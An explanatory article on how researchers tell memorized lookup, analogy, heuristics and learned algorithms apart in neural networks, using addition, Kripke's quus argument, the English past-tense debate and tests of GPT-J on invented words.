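# Telling memorized lookup from learned algorithms in model reasoning

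## Lookup, similarity and algorithm: what is being told apart

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following steps someone wrote out. A training procedure adjusts many numbers inside the network, called weights, until the outputs match the examples well enough. The weights then determine what the network does with any input. Because the finished network contains only numbers, it is often unclear how it produced a correct answer. It may have stored that answer during training, worked from similar answers, combined several rough regularities, or learned a procedure that works for every problem of the kind. Researchers disputed this in the 1980s over a small network that formed English past tenses, and do so today over AI systems that prove theorems.

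Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short groups of digits. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the transformer as a stack of blocks with two layers each: an attention layer, which draws on earlier parts of the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes the result.

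The training distribution consists of the kinds of input in the training examples and their frequencies. Inputs that differ from it systematically, for instance by being longer, are out of distribution. Whether a model looks up or computes its answer matters most for these inputs, since a stored answer is as good as a computed one while the questions stay the same. The practical reason to tell the two apart is trust. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that people need the right answer for the right reason if they are to trust these systems.

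### Four ways to add two numbers

Addition is a convenient test case because the correct procedure is familiar and anyone can check the result. Suppose a network trains on half of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The sum 347 + 285 is in its training set, but 512 + 369 is not.

The network might hold a lookup table of separate input-answer pairs. Given 347 + 285, the network finds the matching entry and returns 632. The table has no entry for 512 + 369, and the network can't work out the answer from entries for similar inputs, because a lookup table treats every input as unrelated to the others.

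A network that works by exemplar retrieval, or analogy, answers a new case by using its similarity to stored cases. The nearest stored sums to 512 + 369 might be 511 + 369 = 880 and 513 + 369 = 882. Copying either answer gives a result that is off by one. Averaging them gives the correct answer, 881, without any step that resembles carrying a digit. The term "pattern retrieval" covers both lookup and exemplar retrieval. A closely related term is "approximate retrieval", which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses to describe how current reasoning systems work.

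A heuristic is a regularity that holds for part of the input range and makes some answers more likely. Suppose one operand in an addition is near 500 and the other near 370, so the sum probably lies between 850 and 900. The last digits are 2 and 9, so the sum ends in 1. Five candidates fit both heuristics, and a third heuristic about the tens digits can cut them to 871 and 881. No single heuristic adds the numbers, but a large enough collection will usually single out the right sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) attribute the arithmetic of language models to such a collection. One neuron (a single unit of the network) in their catalogue makes output tokens such as 5, 05 and 005 more likely.

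An algorithm is a fixed procedure over variables that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. In column addition, one adds the last digits (2 + 9 = 11), writes down 1, carries 1, and moves a column to the left. The instruction refers to "the last digit", whichever digit that is, and works as well in the three-hundredth column as in the third.

| Mechanism | Seen pair: 347 + 285 | Unseen pair in the same range: 512 + 369 | Two 20-digit numbers |
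|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Right | A guess | A guess |
| Exemplar retrieval | Right | Right or close, depending on which neighbours the network stored | Wrong, since no stored case is near |
| Heuristics | Usually right | Usually right, with errors where few regularities apply | Perhaps the last digit right, the whole wrong |
| Algorithm | Right | Right | Right, apart from slips |

A correct answer to the seen pair is consistent with every row. A correct answer to the unseen pair counts against pure lookup but does little to distinguish the other mechanisms from one another. Only the long pair sets the algorithm apart, and even there a network may have learned a procedure but execute it unreliably. If it gets each column right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy will fall gradually with length, from about 97 per cent on three-digit sums to 82 per cent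 on 20-digit ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) instead reports models that were near perfect on sums up to the greatest length in training and whose accuracy collapsed beyond it.

Psychologists drew much the same distinctions for human thought. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) bases them on how a mind or machine matches a new item to what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match, and its condition is more abstract than the animal, since it leaves out size and colour. Similarity requires only a partial match to a stored case as detailed as the new one. Requiring a strict match to an equally detailed case gives what Hahn and Chater call a memory bank, which is a lookup table and cannot generalize. By this standard each heuristic is a small rule,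 and the collection of heuristics differs from an algorithm because it covers a narrower range of cases.

Hahn and Chater caution that a standard trained neural network passes its input through its weights to produce an output, without matching the input to anything. Strictly, then, it uses neither rules nor similarity, and "lookup" or "algorithm" has to describe what the weights do together. Tenenbaum, a psychologist then at Stanford, went further and treated rules and similarity to exemplars as special cases of a single Bayesian learning scheme. He allowed that the distinction may still be useful for describing how a learner approximates that scheme, and mixtures of the two are to be expected.

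### How large the table would have to be

Counting can rule out lookup only if the table would be too large for the model to store. A table of sums for operands from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, cells. Each cell needs 11 bits to hold a result of up to 1,998, so the whole table fits into about 1.4 megabytes. A language model with a billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up more than a thousand times that space. High accuracy on three-digit sums is therefore no argument against lookup, provided that the sums occurred in the training data.

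A lookup table for adding two numbers of up to 20 digits would need 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40 cells. A network with a trillion weights would have to store 10^28 cells in each weight. Training could not fill the table either, because 10^14 tokens of text, even if all of it were sums, would cover at most one cell in 10^26. A network that reliably adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers is therefore not looking up whole sums.

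A network that adds by an algorithm may still look up parts of each sum. Column addition uses a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, which children learn by heart, and applies it repeatedly while keeping track of the carry. So the same network can be a lookup device at the level of a single column and an algorithm at the level of the whole sum. Hahn and Chater, in *Understanding "Rules"* (1998), point out more generally that one can program a similarity-based method out of rules, or build a rule system out of a neural network, and that a claim about mechanism is empty unless one specifies the level it is about.

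### Why correct answers leave the rule open

Any test covers a finite number of inputs, and a finite number of answers always fits more than one function. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now faces 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she had always meant another function, "quus":

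x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

On that reading, the answer should have been 5. All her earlier sums fit quus just as well as addition. She cannot reply that she had settled this case in advance. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the reason: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the sceptic's response to the obvious answer, which is to appeal to what she would have said if asked. Her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime. They therefore fit both addition and "skaddition", a function that equals addition for all the manageable numbers and 5 for the rest. Mistakes are another problem. If someone regularly answers 6 + 5 with 10 and 6 + 6 with 11, her answers alone do not settle whether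 she is adding badly or correctly computing something else.

Kripke's question about what fact makes it true that she meant addition is a question about meaning. Applying all of it to machines would be a stretch, because we can investigate what process runs inside them. But as Barman and colleagues argue, the narrower point about finite evidence applies to machines directly. Quus is also less fanciful for a network than for a person. A network that trains on operands below 1,000 and outputs nonsense above that has learned something close to quus, and nothing in its training counted against it. Testing up to 2,000 would still leave open what happens with larger operands. Kripke's own solution, that a community of speakers corrects anyone who deviates, offers limited help here because a benchmark only records past judgments about a fixed set of cases, and agreement about which answer is correct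 doesn't show what process produced it.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by lookup. Programmers write down every conversation that a person could type within an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. Two systems can therefore behave identically, including in how they would have answered other questions, yet produce that behaviour in entirely different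 ways.

Block himself raised the counting argument as an objection. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that a logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply about the definition, but it is of little use to someone studying a real machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the physical limit. Even a store as large as the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognizes, could sustain only about 37 seconds of conversation, or about 27 if we include the time signals take to cross the store. A universe ten times as old would add roughly half a second.

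Block also considered a smaller design that stores a modest number of conversations and uses a set of tricks for everything else, which might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored human. Shieber's calculation does not apply to that design. For real networks, a pure lookup table can be ruled out quickly, but it is harder to tell an algorithm from a mixture of stored cases and heuristics.

### What other evidence can narrow the choice

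A tester can choose inputs on which the candidate mechanisms disagree. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs either by their ears (pointed or floppy) or by their pupils (slit or round). The two rules agree on ordinary photographs but would disagree on a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils. In a real case she cites, an image classifier recognized horses by a watermark that was on all the horse pictures in the training set. The test did not expose the fault because its pictures came from the same collection. For addition, useful inputs include longer numbers and sums such as 9,999,999 + 1, in which one carry runs through every column.

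Errors can be more informative than correct answers. If a network answers 512 + 369 with 871, it is exactly ten short of the correct 881, as one would expect from a dropped carry. An answer of 880 looks more like the answer to a neighbouring sum, such as 511 + 369. Neither error is conclusive on its own, so the evidence has to come from the pattern over many sums.

Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. The language model Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. In the rest, it must have reached the right total at least partly by some other route. The totals alone could suggest that the model was following the rule with occasional errors, since it got 39 per cent of 35-digit sums right and a steady error rate per column would predict about 48 per cent.

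Hahn and Chater point out that storing instances and inducing a rule can also produce different learning curves and different tolerance for noise. A network that fills a table gets better only at the sums it trains on, whereas one that learns a procedure gets better at unseen sums too. If the training data contains a false sum, such as 347 + 285 = 999, a lookup table will return 999, but a network that has learned to add should return 632 unless it has also memorized the exception.

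Then there is the inside of the network. Hahn and Chater compare two drivers who stop at a red light, one because he knows the traffic rule and the other because he likes the colour. Both conform to the rule, and only the first one's knowledge of it causes him to stop. To establish the equivalent for a network, researchers have to examine its activity, the numbers that its components produce while they process a particular input, and find the circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task. They rely on three techniques:

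- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from the network's activity, for example whether the last column of a sum produces a carry. Success means that the information is present. The network may still make no use of it.
- In ablation, researchers switch off a component, or replace its activity with an average, and observe what stops working. If only sums with a carry suffer, the component probably has to do with carrying. Damage that affects everything is harder to interpret.
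- In activation patching, they copy a component's activity from one input into the run on another. Take 512 + 369, which has a carry out of the last column, and 512 + 361 = 873, which has none. If copying one component's activity from the first run into the second changes the output to 883, the component has transmitted a carry. The number 883 is wrong for both sums, and it is just what an adder with one carry too many would produce.

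The training data also help show whether a model could have stored an answer. Test problems or their answers sometimes appear in the training data, which researchers call contamination, and a good score may then reflect lookup. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sorts correct answers into memorization, comprehension (learned associations) and reasoning. It also describes a milder form of contamination, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type but not the test problem itself. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern. If a search of the training data does not find 512 + 369, that rules out a stored answer to that sum, but exemplar retrieval remains possible if the data contain 511 + 369 and 513 +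 369.

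## The English past tense: a network without rules and its critics

Thousands of regular English verbs form their past tense by adding -ed, as in "walk" and "walked", while about 180 irregular verbs change less predictably, as in "go" and "went". A child has to hear "went" to learn it, much as a lookup table needs an entry for every pair. "Walked" could instead come from an algorithm that adds the ending to any stem, the bare form of the verb. Speakers pronounce that ending as t after a voiceless consonant ("walked"), as d after most other sounds ("jogged") and as an extra syllable after t or d ("patted").

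Two observations suggested that children learn such a rule. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko tested children with nonce words, which are invented words that they could not have memorized. A child who had accepted "rick" as a word for some action tended to say "ricked" for the past tense. The second observation is U-shaped learning, in which children first use a few irregular forms such as "came" correctly, then begin to say "comed" as well, and later return to "came". Adults do not say "comed", so children who say it seem to have discovered the rule and applied it too widely.

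In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a neural network that showed both effects without a built-in rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the comb's regular structure, but the structure comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, not from a rule stored in the wax.

### How the network worked

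The network had to turn the sounds of a stem into the sounds of its past tense. Its input was a fixed set of on-off units with no built-in order, so Rumelhart and McClelland captured the order of sounds in a word by breaking it into overlapping triples. "Came", pronounced with a k, a long a and an m, gives start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 speech sounds, there are more than 42,000 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion weights.

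To shrink the network, they described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is voiced. Each unit then stood for a triple of features. One unit, for example, came on for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air, so it responded to k-a-m and many other triples of sounds. 460 such units were enough to tell the verbs apart. Each triple of sounds switched on 16 of them, plus most of the units that differed only in one of the two outer sounds. They added these extra units to make similar words overlap more, so that what the network learned about one word would carry over to others.

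The network had 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense. A single layer of 211,600 weights, all zero at the start, joined every input unit to every output unit. Each output unit then switched on or off at random, with a probability that depended on its input:

net input = sum of the weights from all active input units

probability of switching on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold) / T))

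The constant T sets how random the unit is. With a threshold of zero, a net input of 45 and T = 15, the unit comes on about 95 per cent of the time.

During training, the program compared every output unit with the correct past tense after each verb. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program added 1 to its weights from all the active input units and lowered its threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, it did the reverse. It didn't change the weights or thresholds of correct units.

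The active output units rarely specified a word exactly, so a separate program scored candidate words by how many of the active features each could account for and gave each a strength between 0 and 1. During training, the candidates for "give" were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved".

### Where the dip came from

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes.

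By the end of the first ten passes, the correct forms of the frequent irregular verbs had a strength above 0.5, and the regularized forms, such as "comed", had a strength of about 0.1. After the new verbs were added, the regularized forms were stronger from about the 11th pass to the 30th, and then the correct forms overtook them again. By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs. It had gone through the same three stages as children, including a period of making errors that were not in its training data.

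A smaller network in the same chapter shows why. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input switches on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The regular output keeps the first two numbers and swaps 7 for 8 or 8 for 7, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible inputs, one is an exception: 1-4-7 stays 1-4-7. After 20 rounds of training on only the exception and one regular pair, the network has learned two unrelated associations and gets each output unit right close to 90 per cent of the time.

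Training then moves to all 18 patterns. In each round, 17 of them push the weights towards swapping 7 and 8, and one pushes the other way. After ten rounds the network swaps 7 and 8 in the exception too. But correct outputs don't change the weights, so as errors on the regular patterns become rare, the exception has a growing influence on the remaining changes. After 500 rounds the network gets nearly everything right. The same thing happened with "came" in the large network. Hundreds of regular verbs strengthened the connections from common stem features to the features of -ed, and "come" has many of those stem features too.

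In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected that the experimenters had produced the dip by changing the training set. They pointed out that the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent exactly where performance fell. They found no similar jump in records of children's speech, where the regular share of verbs stayed near 50 per cent before and after the errors began. Children's errors with English plurals are even harder to explain by a change in the mixture, because irregular nouns are never in the majority. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before his first "foots".

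Pinker and Prince also showed that a learner with explicit rules can go through the same dip. The learner they sketched guesses a rule from each pair of forms, strengthens the rule with every further example, and lets the rules compete. If a rule's score is its fit to the verb times its strength, a rule taken from "speak" and "spoke" might have a fit of 0.75 to "speak" and a strength of 1, for a score of 0.75. The regular rule might have a fit of only 0.2. With a strength of 2 it scores 0.4 and loses, but after a few more regular verbs its strength is 4, its score is 0.8, and the learner says "speaked". Learners with or without explicit rules will produce the error if frequent patterns gain strength and patterns compete, so the dip is poor evidence of whether a child or a network uses such rules.

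### Eighty-six new verbs

To see whether the network had learned more than its 420 pairs, Rumelhart and McClelland froze the weights and gave it 86 rarer verbs, 72 regular and 14 irregular. This time the scoring program searched freely for candidate words, and they counted every candidate with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response.

| Responses to the 72 regular verbs | Number of verbs | Example |
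|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 | "mailed" and "membled" for "mail" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "typeded" for "type" |
| Nothing above the threshold | 6 | "jump" |

The correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the 72 verbs, or 83 per cent. Pinker and Prince counted a verb as a failure if a wrong form passed the threshold, even when the correct form did too, which gives 24 failures and a success rate of 67 per cent. The first count is generous because a speaker has to settle on one form, but theirs is severe because the correct form was sometimes stronger than the wrong one.

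Either count rules out a lookup table of whole verbs. The choice of ending is also evidence against one, since the network never gave a response above the threshold with the wrong one of the three regular endings. It also extended irregular patterns. It had trained on "keep" and "kept", "sleep" and "slept", and "swing" and "swung", but not on "weep" or "cling". For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept", and for "cling" both "clinged" and "clung".

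The failures suggest that the regular ending also depended on such neighbours. The network gave no past tense for "jump", "pump" or "soak", and gave a wrong one for "smoke", which sounds like "soak". Pinker and Prince noticed that the verbs with no output tended to sound like one another or like other verbs the network got wrong. They also noticed that these verbs did not resemble irregular verbs, a similarity that might have explained hesitation in a person. If an algorithm adds an ending to any stem, its success should not depend on how the stem sounds.

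Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated this criticism, noting that children are imperfect too. Berko's kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular form for only 51 per cent of her invented verbs. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because several of Berko's verbs resembled irregular ones ("spow" is close to "throw", and "mott" to "got") and a child had to say a single form aloud. Pinker and Prince added that such tasks underestimate what children can do. The network had also finished its training, whereas children, as Pinker and Prince pointed out, grow into adults, who always know the past tense of "soak".

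Rumelhart and McClelland considered whether the network had learned one large rule or had stored pairs by rote and generalized from them when given a new verb. They thought neither description quite right. The same weights held every pair, so similar pairs blended and reinforced each other. They wrote that the network could not have generalized at all if no two stems had shared any features. In the terms used here, the network used a form of exemplar retrieval in which the exemplars were no longer stored separately.

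### Copying a stem and telling words apart

A rule such as "past tense = stem + d" contains a variable, so it can copy any stem unchanged and add an ending. Pinker and Prince argued that the 1986 network had no equivalent. It could learn to reproduce a stem only feature by feature, through separate weights, so a stem with unfamiliar features might come out damaged, as in "membled", or not at all. Many languages form words by repeating a whole stem, roughly as in "boom-boom", and the network could memorize examples of this but could not learn the general instruction to copy.

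The network could also learn much stranger operations as easily as copying. To reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", it would need a strong connection from each unit for a triple ABC to the unit for CBA instead of to the one for ABC. No known language inflects words by reversing them, so this flexibility counts against the network as a model of people, although it would not be a defect in a machine that only had to get past tenses right.

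Other objections concern information that the network never received. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". The network's input consisted only of sounds, so no amount of training could have taught it to distinguish the two verbs. In baseball, a batter whose fly ball is caught has "flied out", and hardly anyone says "flown out". Pinker and Prince explain that this verb comes from the noun "fly", and that irregular past tenses belong to verb roots, which a noun does not have. For the same reason, an army "ringed" a city and a politician "grandstanded". Speakers must therefore know which word they are using and how it was formed, as well as how it sounds.

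The encoding also made some different words indistinguishable to the network. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight) break down into the same set of triples. A better encoding could fix this, and labels on the input could separate "ring" from "wring". The objection about the variable is more fundamental because it concerns what a layer of weights from particular features to particular features can express.

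### "Plip" and "ploamph"

Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested whether people and the 1986 network treat a new verb differently depending on how much it sounds like verbs they know. This resemblance should matter a great deal if people work by similarity, but not if they add -ed by a rule.

The linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder had already shown a similarity effect for irregular patterns. Of the people they tested, 44 per cent turned the invented verb "spling", which resembles "string", "sling" and "fling", into "splung". For "shink", 24 per cent said "shunk", and for "sid" only 7 per cent said "sud". Nobody had run the equivalent test on regular verbs.

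Verbs that resemble no regular verb are hard to find, because an English-speaking adult has met thousands of regular verbs. Prasada and Pinker made up three kinds of verb. "Plip" rhymes with "clip", "drip", "slip" and many other regular verbs. "Smaig" combines sounds in ways that no English verb does. "Ploamph" breaks the rules for what an English word can sound like. They used only one-syllable words because a network could handle new longer verbs well without having any general rule. Nearly all longer verbs are regular, so a single feature for word length would be enough.

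People reliably produced regular past tenses for both "plip" and "ploamph" and rated them highly. Once the oddness of the stem was taken into account, "ploamphed" sounded no worse than "plipped". Similarity did matter for irregular patterns, as Bybee and Moder had also found. People accepted "splung" as a natural past tense of "spling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". The 1986 network depended on similarity for both regular and irregular forms, and it rarely produced a correct regular form for the stems least like its training verbs.

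This test uses out-of-distribution inputs to separate two mechanisms that are hard to tell apart with ordinary verbs. Prasada and Pinker concluded that people use both, an associative memory for irregular verbs and a rule that adds the regular ending to anything else. They acknowledge that the argument has a weak point, because whether a new word resembles a known one depends on how the system represents sounds. "Ploamph" is unlike every English verb under one representation, but under another it may share just enough with them for analogy to work.

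By 2002, when the two camps debated the question in print, they had derived opposite predictions. On the two-mechanism view, children should learn the regular ending fairly suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair either regular or irregular verbs while largely sparing the other kind. If a single network handles both kinds, children should learn the ending gradually, sound and meaning should have some influence on regular verbs too, and there should be no separate rule system for an injury to damage.

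The dispute soon moved beyond English. The German plural ending -s occurs on only about 7 per cent of nouns, yet German speakers use it for unusual new ones, so a default ending does not have to be the most common. Defenders of networks answered that a network can learn even a rare default from how words are distributed by sound. If irregular words form tight clusters of similar sounds and regular words are scattered between them, the network can learn to treat everything outside the clusters as regular. Hebrew posed a problem for this reply, because its regular and irregular nouns sound alike, yet speakers still extend the regular plural to odd new words.

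Critics also objected that several of the newer networks no longer produced a past tense. These networks had one output unit for each type of change, such as "add -ed" or "change the vowel", and only selected which change to make. A rule outside the network then had to copy the stem and make that change. Such a network may classify verbs by similarity, but the complete system still depends on an algorithm.

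### A modern network takes the test

For years many linguists thought the critics had won. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reopened the debate in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* with an encoder-decoder network, a design developed for machine translation. The encoder reads the sounds of the stem in order, and the decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the encoder's record of each position in the stem. This preserves the order of the sounds, which solves the problem with "albalbal". The network also learns its own representation of each sound, so nobody has to supply phonetic features.

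They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set aside a tenth for the final test. Their baseline was a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules of varying generality from examples.

| Accuracy, per cent | Encoder-decoder network | Rule-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs in training | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Irregular verbs in training | 97.6 | 0 |
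| New regular verbs | 98.9 | 100 |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6 | 0 |

The low score on new irregular verbs is desirable. A person who has never met the past tense of "throw" has every reason to say "throwed", and the network had no more evidence to go on. Some of the new irregular forms it got right had obvious models. "Slung" follows "flung" and "clung", and "withdrew" contains a verb the network had already learned. This network produced no blends such as "ated", which the 1986 network had favoured at times.

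The network made few errors on regular verbs, but some of them changed the stem. It gave "drooled" for "drawl" and "instititionalized" for "institutionalize", both with the correct ending. A rule that copies the stem would not make these errors unless something interfered with its execution, so the old objection about copying still applies, but only to a few cases.

Kirov and Cotterell kept the training set the same throughout, and the broad dip did not clearly appear. Instead, the network switched between forms of individual verbs, such as "clinged" and "clung", several times before settling on the correct one. Some psychologists had described similar switching in children. The lack of a clear dip supports Pinker and Prince's diagnosis of the 1986 curve, but it does not show what causes the dip in children.

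Albright and Hayes had asked volunteers for the past tenses of invented verbs such as "rife", which could become "rifed" or "rofe". To test whether the network could also predict these answers, Kirov and Cotterell compared the share of people who gave each form with the probability that the network assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule-learning program.

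That result came from one trained network. A network's weights usually start from random values, so training the same design again usually gives different final weights. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The copies mostly agreed on the most likely past tense of an invented verb but disagreed on the second most likely. The 2018 figures were near the top of these ranges.

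Each copy of the network may be better treated as one volunteer than as the average person, so Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks, drew 100 answers per verb from each, and pooled them. The correlation with the human data was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. For several verbs, the networks produced an irregular form more often than the regular one, while people preferred the regular one. The older rule-learning program fitted the human data best in six of eight comparisons, which used two kinds of human data and two ways of calculating a correlation.

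Stopping the training early, after ten passes through the verbs, raised the correlations to 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks then got only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right. They did not match adults on both real and invented verbs at any stage of training examined.

### What each kind of evidence settled

Tests on new verbs, like tests on unseen sums, ruled out pure lookup but not analogy, since a model could produce "ricked" by analogy with "kicked" and "picked" as readily as by applying a rule. Both sides at first treated the U-shaped curve as central, but it turned out to reflect the order and mixture of the training data more than the mechanism.

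The 1986 network's errors and its responses to strange-sounding words are better evidence. Together they strongly suggest that its use of the regular ending depended on resemblance to trained verbs. Many readers drew the broader conclusion that neural networks cannot master the regular past tense, which a 2018 test contradicted. But that test used verbs picked at random from the same list as the training verbs, so the score of 98.9 per cent could reflect analogy as well as a rule. Corkery and colleagues suggest a harder test with words such as "out-Gorbachev", which closely resembles few other verbs. Researchers have since tested large language models on invented words too.

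The correlations with human answers measure whether a network resembles people, which is a separate question from whether it learned an algorithm. A machine that forms past tenses with a flawless algorithm could match human hesitations badly, and one that works by analogy could match them well.

Direct evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the network, and researchers have only begun to collect it. Corkery and colleagues found that the decoder's internal activity sorted speech sounds into three groups, which correspond to the three pronunciations of -ed. Stems with similar endings also lay close together in the encoder's activity, as one would expect if the network worked by analogy. Yet one network produced "stup" as the past tense of the invented verb "stip", whose neighbours were regular verbs such as "strip" and "trip". The study did not use ablation or activation patching,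 so it does not show which parts of the network cause an answer. Kirov and Cotterell also left open whether their network handles regular and irregular verbs along one path or two.

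## Invented words put to language models

Large language models do well at forming plurals of invented nouns, a task Berko gave to children. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on such nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, and the models came close to human accuracy. But each noun was a real one with its first consonant changed, such as "rospital" or "mucumber", so a model could produce "rospitals" by analogy with "hospitals" as well as by applying a rule.

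To tell rules from analogy, researchers need a pattern for which the two predict different results. English nouns formed from adjectives provide one. "Available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness", but adjectives ending in -ive and -ous can take either -ity or -ness. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used these nouns to study GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, which let them train a rule learner and an exemplar model on the same words and see which better predicted GPT-J's choices.

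### Two models of one choice

The rule learner is Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL), which Kirov and Cotterell used as a baseline for past tenses. It starts from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity", finds the sounds shared by pairs that change in the same way, and merges narrow rules into broader ones. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words for which it gives the right noun, adjusted for how few words match. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits.

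The exemplar model, called the Generalized Context Model (GCM), comes from research on how people sort things into categories. It stores every word and forms no rules. For a new adjective it calculates

support for -ness = sum of its similarities to all stored adjectives that have a noun in -ness

It does the same for -ity and picks the ending with more support. A few very similar words can outweigh many less similar ones.

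Hofmann and colleagues ran each model in two versions. One counts every word once, and the other counts every occurrence, so frequent words carry more weight. They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They treated the noun that GPT-J gave the higher probability as its choice, and did this with 12 prompts, which gave 600 choices per ending.

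| Adjective ending | Nouns in the Pile, -ity / -ness | Rules, each word once | Rules, weighted by frequency | Exemplars, each word once | Exemplars, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

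The last four columns give the share of GPT-J's choices that each model matched. The scores for -able are identical because all four models always answered -ity, so .893 is the share of GPT-J's choices that were also -ity. For -ish they always answered -ness, and GPT-J chose otherwise only twice in 600 choices, with "turgeishity" and "prienishity". These scores can't be evidence for either mechanism, however high they are. The same problem affects earlier studies that inferred rules from how well language models handle regular grammar, such as subject-verb agreement.

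### "Pepulative" and the other variable cases

On the adjectives in -ive and -ous, the rule learner and the exemplar model agreed only 54 per cent of the time. "Pepulative" shows how they can disagree. Several of the learned rules fit it, and the most reliable one adds -ity after -tive, so both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity". The exemplar model's prediction depends on the word's neighbours. Among adjectives in -lative, 88 have a noun in -ity and 27 have one in -ness, and the version that counts each word once also predicts "pepulativity". But many of the closest neighbours have a very frequent noun in -ness. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, and "manipulativity" only 26. The version that includes frequency predicts "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

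The frequency-weighted exemplar model matched 70.3 per cent of GPT-J's choices over all the adjectives in -ous, compared with 65.7 per cent for the better rule learner, a statistically significant gap. For -ive the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, a gap that Hofmann and colleagues do not mark as significant. When the exemplar model counted each word once instead of weighting it by frequency, it matched GPT-J less often than either version of the rule learner did.

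Even the best model missed about 30 per cent of GPT-J's choices in these two classes, where random guessing would match half. Some misses were probably unavoidable, since each model gives one answer per adjective while GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt. The exemplar model also has no information about meaning, which may influence GPT-J. Still, with this many misses, an untested mechanism might fit as well or better, such as a mixture of rules and stored words or a collection of heuristics about groups of letters.

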